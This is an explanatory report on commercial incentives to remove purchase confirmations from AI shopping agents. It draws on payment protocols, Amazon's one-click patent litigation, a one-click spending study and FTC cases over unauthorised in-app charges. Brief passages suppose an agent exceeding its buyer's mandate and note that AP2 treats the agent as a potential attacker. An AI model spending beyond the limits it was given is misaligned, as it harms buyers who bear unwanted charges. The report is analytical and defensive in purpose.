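# Commercial pressure to remove confirmations from AI agent purchases, and what payment regulation teaches

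## How an AI agent pays, and who gains from fewer confirmations

An AI shopping agent is software, built on an AI model, that searches for goods, chooses among them and pays on a person's behalf. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which such an agent carries out some or all of the purchase. The term covers a chatbot that compares running shoes and then sends the shopper to a shop's website to pay, as well as an agent that watches air fares for weeks and books a seat when the price falls below a figure the traveller set. Primer's *Agentic commerce*, a guide from a company that sells payment software to merchants, calls the chatbot case "agent-assisted" and the air-fare case "agent-led".

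Until recently, a person pressed "buy" for almost every online purchase, and the payment system developed around that step. A confirmation is a step in which the person approves a particular purchase before it goes through. An AI agent can ask for one or complete the purchase alone. Confirmations are one kind of friction, meaning any step, delay or effort between wanting something and having paid for it. Friction makes some shoppers give up, and merchants track this with the conversion rate, the share of started checkouts that end in a completed payment. Companies that depend on completed sales for income therefore have an ongoing reason to remove confirmations. It is an open question which confirmations could remain under that pressure.

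The sums at stake are still small. Wahba (2026) reported in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Wahba also reported that AI assistants accounted for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes buying without any human confirmation as still limited.

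### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* describes an ordinary card payment as a four-party system of a cardholder, a merchant and two banks. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card. The acquirer is the bank or processor that takes card payments for the merchant. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two. In a three-party system, such as American Express's, the network provider does both banks' jobs. A buyer who tells an agent to find road-running shoes for under $150 adds one more company, the agent provider, such as OpenAI or Google.

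1. The buyer gives the instruction. The agent can read back what it understood (size, top price, type of shoe) and ask the buyer to approve that reading.
2. The agent searches and compares. It can stop at a shortlist and let the buyer pick, or pick for itself. Suppose it settles on a pair at $138.
3. The merchant returns a final basket with tax and delivery included. The agent can show the buyer the item, the shop, the total and the card, and wait for a yes.
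4. The wallet that holds the card details can ask for a fingerprint or a face scan, to establish that the yes came from the card's owner.
5. The card network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Nobody needs to ask the buyer anything here.
6. The agent gives the token to the merchant. The merchant can demand a log-in, or a code sent by text message, before it takes the order.
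7. The merchant's processor passes the request to the acquirer, which routes it over the network to the issuer. The issuer approves, declines, or challenges the buyer through 3-D Secure, the card networks' protocol by which an issuer authenticates an online buyer.
8. The money moves. The acquirer pays the merchant, minus fees, and the whole process usually takes one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The buyer can still return the shoes, or dispute the payment with the issuer and seek a chargeback, which reverses it.

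The basket, fingerprint and token steps follow the order given for OpenAI's wallet in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026). The agent provider controls the questions at the start, and the merchant and the issuer control the ones near the end. Each can ask without the others' permission. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), any party can issue a challenge, and the buyer has to answer it before the payment proceeds (*Life of a Transaction*, AP2 documentation).

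A buyer can instead tell the agent to "buy these shoes when they drop below $150" and go to bed. The agent then asks for approval once, at the start, and skips the shortlist, basket and fingerprint steps at the time of purchase. Under AP2, the buyer approves the agent's understanding of the request, and a merchant that doubts whether its shoes fit the description can ask the buyer to return and confirm. The issuer can also still send a challenge, but if the buyer is asleep, the sale would probably fail.

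### Four jobs that one fingerprint can do

One tap on a phone can do several things at once, so people in the industry often speak of them as one, although they can easily happen separately.

Confirming the choice means approving a specific purchase, such as a particular pair of shoes in a given size, from a given shop, at a given total. Authentication is proof that the person approving a payment is the account holder. Authorisation is the account holder's consent to the payment. Bankers also use "authorisation" for the issuer's approval of a card transaction, but "bank approval" is a clearer name for that. A mandate is a recorded instruction that permits later payments within stated limits.

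Suppose the agent misreads the request and puts trail shoes in the basket. Checking the buyer's fingerprint and approving the payment won't catch the mistake, so someone has to look at the basket. But a thief with a stolen card will confirm any basket, so a rule that requires only confirmation, without authentication, can let the theft through. With the overnight instruction, the buyer has authenticated and consented to a payment within limits, but nobody confirms the particular pair the agent buys. A rule that requires only authentication can therefore leave the choice of goods entirely to the software.

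*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's technical specification, shows how engineers try to use an advance mandate to provide some of the protection of a confirmation. The specification also uses "mandate" for the approval of a finished basket, which is wider than ordinary banking usage. A buyer who is present sees the finished basket and signs it. If the buyer will be absent, they sign a set of constraints beforehand, and the agent later signs the finished basket with its own cryptographic key. The merchant must then test the basket against every constraint it receives and refuse the order if one fails. The specification also requires the screen on which the buyer gives consent to run deterministic code without a language model, because it treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

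Under this arrangement, a merchant's software can check a purchase against limits the buyer wrote down, such as a $150 ceiling, but not against preferences the buyer didn't think to include, such as a dislike of orange.

### What each party gains, and what it fears

Everybody on the selling side earns something when the shoe purchase goes through. The merchant's bank, the processors, the network and the buyer's bank each take a small part of the card payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How the Credit Card Competition Act of 2023 Could Affect Consumers* (2023). The merchant usually has the most at stake. Primer cites a 2026 benchmark from the research firm Baymard that puts average cart abandonment at roughly 70%, and argues that agents acting on rules set in advance would leave fewer points at which a customer can abandon a purchase. The 70% overstates the sales lost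 to confirmations, since plenty of people fill a basket just to compare prices, and Primer has a commercial interest because it sells software. But retailers do worry about friction. Wahba quotes Tony Spring, chief executive of Macy's, asking of the new tools, "how do we make sure it doesn't add more friction?"

Agent providers want shoppers to complete purchases inside the provider's own product. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview in which Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, said of shoppers that "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". Providers' direct revenue from these sales varies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's earlier Instant Checkout charged merchants 4% of the transaction, which merchants thought too expensive. OpenAI's wallet takes no cut at first, according to the Chinese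 financial site 金融界's *OpenAI联合美国运通、万事达和Visa推出ChatGPT钱包，初期仅限美国成年Pro用户* (2026).

The same companies have reasons to keep a check, and the most visible one is that people do not yet trust the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises the wallet's security check on every purchase. According to Global News, Visa executive Jack Forestell said that trust would take time to build and that customers would have to approve each transaction during the test phase. This reason for keeping confirmations will weaken as trust grows. OpenAI already expects people to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within set limits, according to a statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a similar plan for its wallet, in which a person reviews every request today and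 will later choose when the agent may act alone.

Banks and retailers worry that customers will overspend, that agents will buy the wrong item, or that customers will deny having authorised the payment, according to Fortune. An issuer earns a small fraction of the $138 but may face a dispute over the full amount. The law firm Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) points out that banks risk losing touch with their customers as agents come between them. A challenge in the bank's own app also keeps the bank visible to the customer.

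Card networks have reasons both to remove confirmations and to keep them. They earn money on transaction volume, which depends on people believing that cards are safe. Mastercard's Sherri Haymond said an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa*, 2026). But Mastercard's playbook calls buying without a second confirmation "the next evolution".

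In the talk *Agentic commerce under the hood*, Marvin Duddek of the payment processor Stripe told merchants that the company had seen no material increase in fraud through agents, partly because people were still in the loop for many of the purchases. A low fraud rate with these human checks in place is poor evidence of what the rate would be without them.

Merchants have their own reasons to be cautious. If an agent buys the wrong shoes, the merchant faces return postage and perhaps a dispute. Merchants also lose information that helps them detect fraud, because their software normally tracks how a customer browses, and an agent may send only a payment request. Primer describes a test in which the fraud-screening company Riskified placed an order with a fake identity and a wrong billing address through an early agent checkout. The agent checkout accepted the order, while the merchant's ordinary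 checkout declined it and blocked the account. Riskified sells protection against this kind of fraud, and Primer describes only one order, so the test shows that an agent checkout can miss fraud that an ordinary checkout catches, but not how often this happens.

Then there is a motive that has nothing to do with protecting anyone. Merchants want shoppers on their own pages, where they can show other goods and learn what people like. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) found retailers drawing the line in different places:

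- QVC lets agents complete purchases.
- Tapestry, which owns Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.
- Walmart's agent Sparky takes over the basket when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's Gemini.
- Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own.

Sending the shopper to the merchant's page lets a person see the basket before paying, so it serves as an unintended confirmation. This lasts only until the merchant has its own buying agent. By November 2026, two technology companies were offering such agents to merchants generally, according to PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026).

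### When does dropping a check pay?

A simple model puts these motives on one scale. A merchant gains from dropping a confirmation when the margin on the sales it recovers exceeds its own share of the harm it adds:

L × m > s × U × h

Here L is the number of orders lost because of the confirmation, m is the merchant's margin on each, U is the number of extra unwanted orders placed without the confirmation, h is the harm from each of those, and s is the share of that harm the merchant bears.

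Suppose a merchant has 1,000 orders of $80 and makes $8 on each. Requiring confirmation loses 50 of these orders, which costs the merchant $400. Without confirmation, 10 orders go through that the buyers did not want. If the harm from each is its full price, the total is $800. The merchant keeps the confirmation only if it bears more than half of that harm. If it bears 40%, it pays $320 to gain $400, so it drops the confirmation and comes out $80 ahead, while buyers and banks bear the other $480.

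The threshold depends heavily on the margin. A seller of digital goods making $24 on each order would recover $1,200 and would drop the check even if it bore all of the harm. A grocer making $2.40 would recover $120 and would keep the check if it bore more than 15% of the harm. The price of the goods makes no difference by itself, since it scales the recovered profit and the harm equally.

The same calculation applies to any party that can impose a check. The table below uses the 4% fee that Fortune reported for Instant Checkout as the agent provider's rate, and an invented rate of 1.5% for the issuer.

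| Party | Earns on an $80 order | Gains from 50 recovered orders | Keeps the check if its share of the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | $8.00 | $400 | 50% |
| Agent provider | $3.20 | $160 | 20% |
| Issuer | $1.20 | $60 | 7.5% |

On these numbers, a share of the loss that gives the issuer a reason to insist on a check can be too small to give the merchant one. How the loss is split depends heavily on the card networks' dispute rules.

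Some of the factors the model leaves out favour removing the check. It includes no benefit to the buyers among the 50 who wanted the goods. If each of them valued the purchase at $8 more than its price, that would add $400 of benefit, and the gains from dropping the check would equal the $800 of harm. Better agents would also make fewer mistakes. If unwanted orders fell from 10 to 5, a merchant would break even on keeping the check only if it bore all of the harm.

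Other omissions have the opposite effect, or at least hide the harm from the people deciding. The 50 recovered orders appear in the conversion rate within days, while the 10 unwanted ones appear weeks later as returns and disputes. Some never appear, because a buyer who finds returning the shoes too much trouble keeps them, and the merchant records an ordinary sale. A merchant that tests two versions of its checkout for two weeks will therefore tend to see the benefit and miss much of the harm. However, the model also ignores that a merchant that depends on repeat customers loses more from an angry buyer than the price of one order.

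### The case against confirmations

Some of the 50 people who gave up had second thoughts, so the confirmation worked as intended. Others mistyped a code or had no phone signal, and went without something they wanted. Amazon's one-click checkout is the best-known attempt to keep such buyers. Agents add another way to lose them. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI has warned that some websites may unintentionally block agent purchases and that fraud systems may flag legitimate ones.

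Some purchases can fail if the agent has to wait for confirmation. Mastercard's playbook gives the example of concert tickets that go on sale at 10 a.m. while the fan is unavailable. The fan chooses the budget, seats and ticket sellers beforehand, and would probably miss out on the tickets if the agent had to ask for approval at 10.01. Freshfields asks, without answering, whether Britain's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, effectively obliges them to accommodate autonomous payments when customers want them. It also describes a pre-funded wallet from which the agent can spend up to a fixed budget without further approval. This limits the loss but doesn't prevent unwanted purchases within the budget, such as a pair of trail shoes.

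Checks are also harder for some people than for others. A face scan or a texted code assumes a suitable phone, decent eyesight and steady hands, and an honest person who shares a phone with a relative may still fail. Often the same people find ordinary checkout pages hardest to use and would benefit most from an agent. This is a strong argument for offering several ways to confirm, but a weaker one for removing confirmation, because these people may also find it hardest to get a refund.

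Finally, friction can protect companies that are already large. Mastercard's playbook advises merchants to give "reduced friction" to agents certified by the card networks and to keep standard or heavier checks for the rest, including open-source agents that people run on their own computers. Certified agents come with verified identities and a route for disputes, which is a sound reason to treat them differently. But Mastercard runs one of the certification programmes, and its playbook describes the people behind uncertified agents as real customers with genuine intent to buy. Merchants can also block agents entirely. In March 2026 a federal court ruled in Amazon v. Perplexity that a user's consent is not the same as the platform's authorisation, and the playbook interprets this to mean that merchants still have the right to control which agents reach their systems. On that reading, Amazon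 can shut out a rival's agent even when the customer has approved the purchase.

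## Amazon's one-click checkout

In September 1997 Amazon, then mainly a bookseller, began letting returning customers order an item with a single click. At most online shops, buyers put items in a virtual cart, went to a checkout page, entered or checked an address and a card number, and pressed a final button to place the order. Amazon removed every step after choosing the item. It obtained a US patent on the method in 1999, and until 2017 American rivals needed its permission to remove the same steps. The patent therefore unintentionally protected the ordinary checkout for 18 years.

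### How it worked

*Method and system for placing a purchase order via a communications network* (Hartman, Bezos and colleagues, 1999), the one-click patent, describes a method that depends on details the shop already holds. Amazon's server keeps the name, address and card number from an earlier order and puts a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, on the customer's computer. When that computer requests a product page, the server looks up the number and adds a one-click button to the page. Near the button, the customer sees just enough to recognise the account, such as a name, a label for the address ("at home") and the last five digits of a card. The click sends the identifying number and the item to the server, which fills in the stored details.

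The next page shows that the order has gone through and lets the customer review or change it, so one-click moved the review from before the purchase to after it. In one version, the server also combines orders that a customer places within 90 minutes of each other, to save on shipping.

Amazon still sells this way through its "Add to Delivery" button, which orders an item with no cart or checkout and charges the card from an earlier order. According to Amazon's help page, customers can undo the purchase in the pop-up that follows. An undo button probably prevents fewer sales than a confirmation does, but it probably also catches fewer mistakes, because a customer who does nothing has still bought the item.

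Amazon's one-click checkout kept the click as a confirmation but removed the step where the buyer reviews the whole order, including the address and card. An advance mandate to an AI agent removes the click as well.

Authentication became weaker too. The server recognised a computer rather than a person, and Hartman and colleagues warn that customers may not want the feature on a computer that somebody else uses. A customer might have to log in to see or change the delivery address, but not to place an order. A flatmate could therefore buy a book on the account, but it would go to the account holder's chosen address, which limits what a thief can gain. This safeguard doesn't cover downloads, which can arrive on the device that ordered them.

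### Amazon against Barnes & Noble

The patent covers showing a buyer an item and sending the order "in response to only a single action", without a shopping cart. The action can be a click, a spoken sound or a press on a television remote control. Quartz remarked that any novice programmer could have built such a system, so the patent, rather than technical difficulty, kept competitors out.

Barnes & Noble's online shop launched its own one-click checkout, Express Lane, in May 1998 with the words "Buy it now with just 1 click!" Amazon sued in October 1999, about three weeks after its patent issued. In *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.*, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction in time for most of the Christmas season (Pechman, 1999). The evidence included an industry figure that shoppers abandoned 65% of their carts, and Barnes & Noble named several other retailers that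 had also begun to offer single-action ordering. So shops had started removing the checkout within about two years of Amazon's launch, before anyone had measured the effect carefully.

Pechman also explained that Barnes & Noble could comply by requiring customers to take one more action to confirm an order. Barnes & Noble then added a second click, according to the law firm Harness IP (2024). The court order had restored a confirmation step, but for Amazon's benefit rather than the customer's. The legal test depended on the number of actions, so a second click passed it whether or not the customer read anything first. A consumer-protection rule that required only an extra step would be just as easy to satisfy.

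The injunction lasted 14 months. On appeal, Clevenger (2001), in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Barnesandnoble.com, Inc.*, agreed that Barnes & Noble had probably infringed the patent but found serious doubts about whether the patent was valid. One reason was that in the mid-1990s the online service CompuServe had let subscribers type in a stock symbol and then buy a chart for 50 cents with a single click. Clevenger also noted that Amazon had submitted no evidence that single-action ordering reduced the number of abandoned carts. Pechman had accepted the broader point that fewer steps make a customer more likely to finish a purchase.

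Amazon (2001) said it expected to win at trial. The companies settled on confidential terms in 2002, so no trial decided whether the patent was valid. The US Patent Office ordered a re-examination in 2006, but the patent remained in force until it expired.

Apple was the first company to license one-click and had approached Amazon itself, according to CIOL's *Apple licenses Amazon's 1-Click technology*. Apple (2000) announced the deal as part of a wider exchange of patent rights and put one-click on every product in its online store the same day, including a downloadable $49 video editor. Apple reportedly paid $1 million for the licence (Quartz's *Steve Jobs licensed Amazon's one-click patent for $1 million*). It went on to use the method in iTunes and in its App Store, where charges made without a password later led to legal action.

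### What happened when the patent expired

The patent expired in September 2017, 20 years after Amazon applied for it, and Retail Dive pointed out that other retailers would then need no licence. Unal and Park (2021) report in *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* that Magento, which makes software for online shops, introduced "Instant Purchase" in December 2017. Shopify, another supplier, released its own version, and one-click ordering later appeared on social media platforms such as Instagram.

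One-click checkout spread less widely than this suggests. Some years later, RetailWire published *Why Hasn't One-Click Checkout Gained Much Traction Beyond Amazon?* The patent also applied only in the United States, so the Asian retailer that Unal and Park studied had always been free to copy Amazon, but it didn't do so until January 2017.

Part of the explanation is probably that one-click works only for customers whose card and address the shop already has. Amazon has many such customers, but a small shop sees more first-time visitors, who have to fill in the form anyway. A supplier such as Magento can build the button once and offer it to thousands of shops, but those shops still won't have a stored card for every visitor. When the patent ended, shops could legally drop the checkout, but how much they gained commercially from doing so still varied.

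### How much more people spent

Unal and Park, marketing researchers at Cornell University, compared 977 customers who signed up for one-click buying at the Asian retailer between January and September 2017 with a pool of 17,229 online customers who had not. The retailer sells shoes, clothes and other consumer goods.

A direct comparison would have been misleading because the customers who signed up were already spending $14.98 a month online, against $6.21 for the others. The researchers therefore estimated each customer's likelihood of signing up from past spending, visits, returns, age, region and other characteristics. They then matched customers who signed up with customers who had similar scores but did not, which gave 801 pairs. Before sign-up, the two matched groups spent almost the same, $11.61 and $11.17 a month. In the following year, the one-click customers spent $17.32 a month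 and the others $12.50.

The working paper estimates that one-click checkout increased spending by an average of 17.4% over 12 months. The journal version, *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023), reports a larger increase. Spending rose by 28.5% over 15 months and the number of orders by 43%, according to Cornell's summary, *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study* (Lee, 2023).

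Most of this gap probably comes from the choice of scale. The matched customers placed about one order every three months, so most months contained a zero. The working paper added one to every figure and then took logarithms. Its 5.1% rise in orders is therefore a rise in "orders plus one", which understates the change. It also reports monthly increases of $3.48 in spending, 0.14 orders and 0.18 items. Dividing these by the customers' earlier averages gives percentages close to the published ones.

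| Change after sign-up | Working paper, log scale | Working paper, plain figures divided by earlier average | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 17.4% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Orders | 5.1% | 40% | 43% |
| Items (per order in the working paper) | 6.2% | 33% | 36% |

The plain figures are imprecise. The standard error on the $3.48 is $1.67, so the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 20 cents to $6.75 a month. It is much more certain that spending rose than by how much.

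Some of the effect was novelty. On the log scale, Unal and Park found an increase of 29.7% over the first three months, 23.4% over six and 17.4% over twelve. When they estimated the later months separately, the effect dropped after the third month and then stayed about the same for the rest of the year.

A harder problem is that customers chose whether to sign up. A new parent who expects to buy more might turn on one-click for that reason, and would have spent more without it. Matching customers on past behaviour cannot remove this bias. Unal and Park also compared early adopters with people who signed up a few months later, and got nearly the same three-month result (28.4%). This addresses the objection that one-click users are a different kind of person, but not the objection that people sign up just when they are about to buy more. Unal and Park calculated that an unmeasured influence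 would have to raise the odds of signing up by about 80% to cancel the result, which is a large effect but a possible one.

The sample is also limited to customers who stayed registered until the study ended in August 2018, so it excludes anyone who turned the feature off after ordering something by accident.

### What the extra purchases were

The increase could consist of items people wanted but would previously have abandoned at the checkout, impulse purchases, or items they would otherwise have bought elsewhere. The merchant earns income from all three, but the buyer benefits from the first and may be worse off from the second.

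Lee reports that visits to the website rose by 7% while orders rose by 43%, so customers placed about a third more orders per visit. The working paper reports a larger rise in visits, 18.5% on its log scale, which would make the increase in orders per visit smaller. Either fewer abandoned carts or more impulse buying could explain the increase, but Unal and Park did not track what happened to carts.

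Their explanation is "engagement": an easier checkout made people visit more often, look at more pages and buy from more categories. This may be right, but people who buy more usually browse more too, so engagement is hard to separate from the increase in spending it is supposed to explain. A more useful finding is that customers who tended to buy the same things repeatedly increased their spending more than those who liked to try new products, which fits convenience better than impulse buying.

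Unal and Park tested for impulse buying by looking at returns, reasoning that people send back what they regret. The number of returned items rose by 1.4% and the returned share of purchases by 0.8%, which the researchers considered small beside the rise in purchases. But these percentages come from the same log scale and understate the change. If people usually return one item at a time, 1.4% means roughly 0.02 more returned items per customer per month. Customers placed only 0.14 more orders a month, so there was about one extra return for every seven extra orders.

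This may be normal for a shop that sells shoes and clothes. It is weak evidence either way, because returns don't include purchases that people regretted but kept. Unal and Park also cite an experiment by Dutta and colleagues (2003) in which people who paid in one step remembered their past spending less well than people who paid in several. Customers who remember their spending poorly may not feel the regret that would lead them to return a purchase.

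The retailer's data provide even less evidence about sales taken from competitors. Its own physical shops lost no measurable business to the website. Lee reports that the researchers suggested the extra sales may have come from rivals without a quick checkout, but they had no data on what the retailer's customers bought elsewhere. They also say the effect is unclear once competitors also offer quick checkout.

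If many of the sales did come from rivals, the result overstates what shops as a group would gain from dropping the longer checkout. Each shop would still have a reason to drop it, because a sale taken from a competitor earns the same margin as one recovered from an abandoned cart. Once every shop had a one-click button, most of that advantage would be gone, but a shop that went back to the longer checkout alone could expect to lose customers. The patent held this competition back in the United States for as long as Amazon could enforce it, because it bound rivals regardless of how much they stood to gain from one-click checkout. That constraint ended on a date fixed 20 years earlier.

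## App-store charges without a password, and other purchases nobody confirmed

The person who taps "buy" in an app store is often not the person who pays. Many games in Apple's App Store were free to install and made money from in-app charges. When a player tapped a button for virtual coins or pet food, Apple billed the account holder. Many players were small children. Between 2014 and 2022, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought cases against Apple, Google, Amazon and the game maker Epic Games over charges that account holders had not agreed to.

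### Apple's 15-minute window

Apple's devices often stored the account password for 15 minutes after someone typed it. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Apple, if a parent entered it to install a free game and then handed over the phone, a child could buy things in the game without a password during that time. In March 2011 Apple added a password prompt to in-game purchases. The prompt gave no information about the charge, and Apple didn't tell users that entering the password started another 15-minute window.

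Someone still had to confirm each purchase by pressing "Buy" in a box that showed the item and its price, but a child could do this and spend a parent's money. One customer reported that a niece who did not know the password had spent $113.46 on a penguin racing game during the window. One parent's daughter spent $2,600 in *Tap Pet Hotel*. *Dragon Story*, which Apple listed as suitable from age four, sold gold for real money (up to $99.99 at a time) on the same screen as food that cost only game currency.

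Apple kept 30% of each charge, and its stated policy was that all sales were final. In the earlier calculation for merchants, unwanted orders cost the seller money. The calculation changes here because virtual gold costs almost nothing to supply and involves no physical returns, so an unwanted purchase was income unless the parent got a refund.

Apple settled in January 2014 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued that March, gave Apple until the end of the month to start obtaining "express, informed consent" before billing. It also required Apple to fully refund children's unauthorised charges, totalling at least $32.5 million. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told staff that the settlement required only what Apple was already going to do, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple to Refund at Least $32.5 Million in App Purchases*.

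Ramirez and Brill (2014) explained in *Statement of Chairwoman Edith Ramirez and Commissioner Julie Brill* that Apple could keep the window if it told parents about it, which would take a few words on an existing prompt. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, arguing that the charges affected a tiny percentage of Apple's customers and that Apple already had enough commercial reason to explain the window. Ramirez and Brill replied that customers can't punish a company for a charge they don't understand, and that two-year phone contracts slow their leaving. Apple had left the prompt unexplained for more than two and a half years, despite tens of thousands of complaints, which supports the majority's view that commercial incentives were not enough.

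Wright also thought the FTC should have studied how customers react to different disclosures before suing. The majority thought this unnecessary because adding a few words was such a small burden. That is a fair point about the burden, but it left open whether parents would read the words.

### Google and Amazon start with no password

When Google introduced in-app charges in March 2011, it required no password, although the press had already covered the problem at Apple. The FTC's *Complaint* against Google says that people began complaining within weeks. According to notes from an internal meeting in February 2012, many cancelled orders were due to "family fraud (kid takes phone and buys lots of food for virtual fish)". That June, a product manager wrote that nearly 80% of chargebacks came from purchases by people the customer knew.

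Google began to require a password in mid- to late 2012, but entering it opened an undisclosed 30-minute window in which further purchases needed no password. Disputes through card issuers may have prompted the new requirement, because they cost a seller money in a way that complaints alone do not, but the timing is the only evidence for this. In September 2014, Google settled with the FTC and agreed to give full refunds of at least $19 million (FTC, 2014). The order became final that December.

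Amazon also launched app-store charges without requiring a password, in November 2011. By December, employees were calling the situation a "near house on fire", according to the FTC's complaint against the company (2014). In March 2012 Amazon began asking for a password, but only for single charges above $20. One employee observed that parents would be more upset about a $99 purchase made without a password than a $20 one.

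The $20 threshold applied to each charge separately. *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016), by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that it missed smaller charges that together exceeded $20. A child could buy ten items at $19.99, spend $199.90 and never see a password prompt. Amazon's employees were writing about a "house on fire" again in July 2012. An AI agent with a limit on each purchase but none on the total would have the same gap, and it could repeat purchases faster than a child.

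The FTC told Amazon in August 2012 that it was investigating. Kelley Drye reports that from February 2013 Amazon asked for a password when a charge was over $20, when it followed another within five minutes, or when parental controls were on. Entering the password often authorised further purchases for the next hour. In June 2014 Amazon began getting account holders' informed consent on its newer devices, and the FTC sued the following month.

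### The judgment against Amazon

Apple and Google settled their in-app purchase cases, so Amazon's is the only one in which a court decided whether the practice was legal. On 26 April 2016, John Coughenour, a federal judge in Seattle, ruled for the FTC without a trial. US law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC published his main responses to Amazon's arguments on each part of this test.

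Amazon argued that customers had suffered no injury because it gave generous refunds. Coughenour answered that many customers probably never noticed the charges, and that time spent seeking a refund was an injury. Amazon also argued that a reasonable customer would have seen the risk and avoided it. But when in-app charges were new, most people did not know they existed, and the apps were labeled "FREE".

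Finally, Amazon argued that leaving out the password benefited customers because they prefer a seamless purchase. Coughenour accepted that people might want this but saw no conflict between a smooth purchase and a request for permission. He said a clear request at the start could even be "more seamless" than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas". The $20 threshold and the rules that followed it did little for Amazon's defence because they interrupted some purchases without ensuring that the account holder had agreed to the rest.

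The remedy was milder than the FTC wanted. Judge Coughenour refused an injunction that would have brought 20 years of oversight, noting that Amazon had already changed its practices (Carrier Management, 2016). He also rejected a lump-sum payment of $26.5 million and ordered a year-long claims process instead (Fortune, 2016). Both sides dropped their appeals in April 2017. Up to $70 million in charges was eligible for refunds, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2021), while the FTC estimated unauthorised charges at $86 million.

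Amazon kept 30% of each charge. If it had to refund the whole charge and could not recover the developer's 70%, it would lose money overall only if customers reclaimed more than 30% of what their children had spent. The lump sum was about 31% of the FTC's estimate, so paying it would have cost Amazon roughly what it had earned. A claims process could cost Amazon much more or much less, depending on how many parents filed claims.

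The court had blacked out parts of its ruling, so outsiders could not easily judge how large the problem was. In Public Citizen's *Motion to Unseal and Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support Thereof* (2016), lawyers for a law professor and a trade publisher asked the court to release those parts. They included unauthorised charges as a share of all in-app charges, probably the most useful figure for deciding whether a password is worth the trouble.

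### Epic Games and the single button

Epic's game *Fortnite* removed even the box with a "Buy" button. Players bought the game's currency, V-Bucks, with real money and exchanged it for outfits and other items. One press of a button could complete an exchange, and the FTC described the button layout as counterintuitive and inconsistent. Video Games Chronicle's *FTC finalises order that Epic must pay $245m to consumers* reports that a player could spend V-Bucks while trying to wake the game from sleep. Both adults and children made these mistakes. Some had not meant to buy anything, unlike in Apple's store, where somebody had at least chosen the item.

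Meyer explains in a Loyola University Chicago law blog that Epic saved players' card details without their knowledge or consent. Children could then also spend real money, buying V-Bucks on a parent's card without a PIN or password. Epic later added a small checkbox for a one-time payment, but it still saved the card of anyone who overlooked it.

The law firm Venable (2022) reports that the FTC alleged Epic had ignored more than a million complaints and repeated warnings from its own employees, and had deliberately hidden its cancellation and refund features. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card issuers, so a parent who disputed a $50 charge could leave the child without access to everything the family had already bought.

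Epic settled in December 2022, and the order became final in March 2023. Epic had to pay $245 million for refunds, in addition to a separate $275 million penalty over children's privacy. It can no longer charge players without their affirmative consent or lock them out for disputing a charge. According to the National Law Review, it must also give users a simple way to withdraw consent at any time.

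### Would an instruction to an agent count as consent?

The Apple order has the most detailed definition of express, informed consent in these cases. It binds only Apple, but it gives a good idea of what the FTC would look for. Apple must offer a choice to give or withhold consent. The customer must then do something that communicates informed agreement, near a clear statement of the billing terms. The request must also be designed so that the person answering is likely to be the account holder.

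For a single charge, the terms are the item, the exact amount and the account to be charged. The order also allows consent to future charges, which makes it relevant to agents. For those charges, Apple must state the scope of the consent (including how long it lasts and which apps it covers), the account to be charged, and how to change or withdraw the consent. Apple must ask for this consent at least once on each device.

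Suppose someone tells an agent, "keep us stocked with groceries", and the agent starts ordering with a saved card. The instruction is an affirmative act, but it sets no end date and names no shops, and the provider has not explained which card it will charge or how to stop the orders. A child or a guest could have given the instruction. These purchases would almost certainly fail the standard in the Apple order.

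The provider could fix most of this with one screen that shows the shops, the spending limit, the end date, the card and an off switch, and asks for a fingerprint. That would probably pass, because the FTC was willing to let a child make unlimited purchases for 15 minutes if Apple told the parent first, so the agency would have difficulty objecting to an agent with a written budget. The definition does not mention a spending limit, although a regulator could reasonably treat one as part of the scope.

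An agent provider also has a defence that Apple lacked, because the buyer chose the agent and told it to spend money. The owner of the penguin account had given no such permission. If the agent stays within limits that the provider explained clearly, a court might well decide that the buyer could have avoided the harm by setting narrower limits. The defence is much weaker if the agent exceeds the limits it was given, for example by buying trail shoes when the mandate covers only road shoes.

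A customer who consents to future charges agrees to a range of purchases rather than to each item, so that consent also covers the orange shoes that fit the instruction but not the buyer's taste. The test protects people from terms they didn't know about, but much less from a bad choice made within terms they accepted. A company could meet it and still remove every confirmation after the first.

Coughenour had ruled earlier in the Amazon case that "express informed consent" was not a new legal standard, according to Courthouse News. The question is still whether the practice is unfair, so a provider that used a perfect consent screen but knew its agent often misread instructions could still be sued. With agents, it may also be harder to decide whom to sue. Apple took the consent and billed the customer, but an agent's provider may take the consent while a merchant does the billing.

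### Europe's order button

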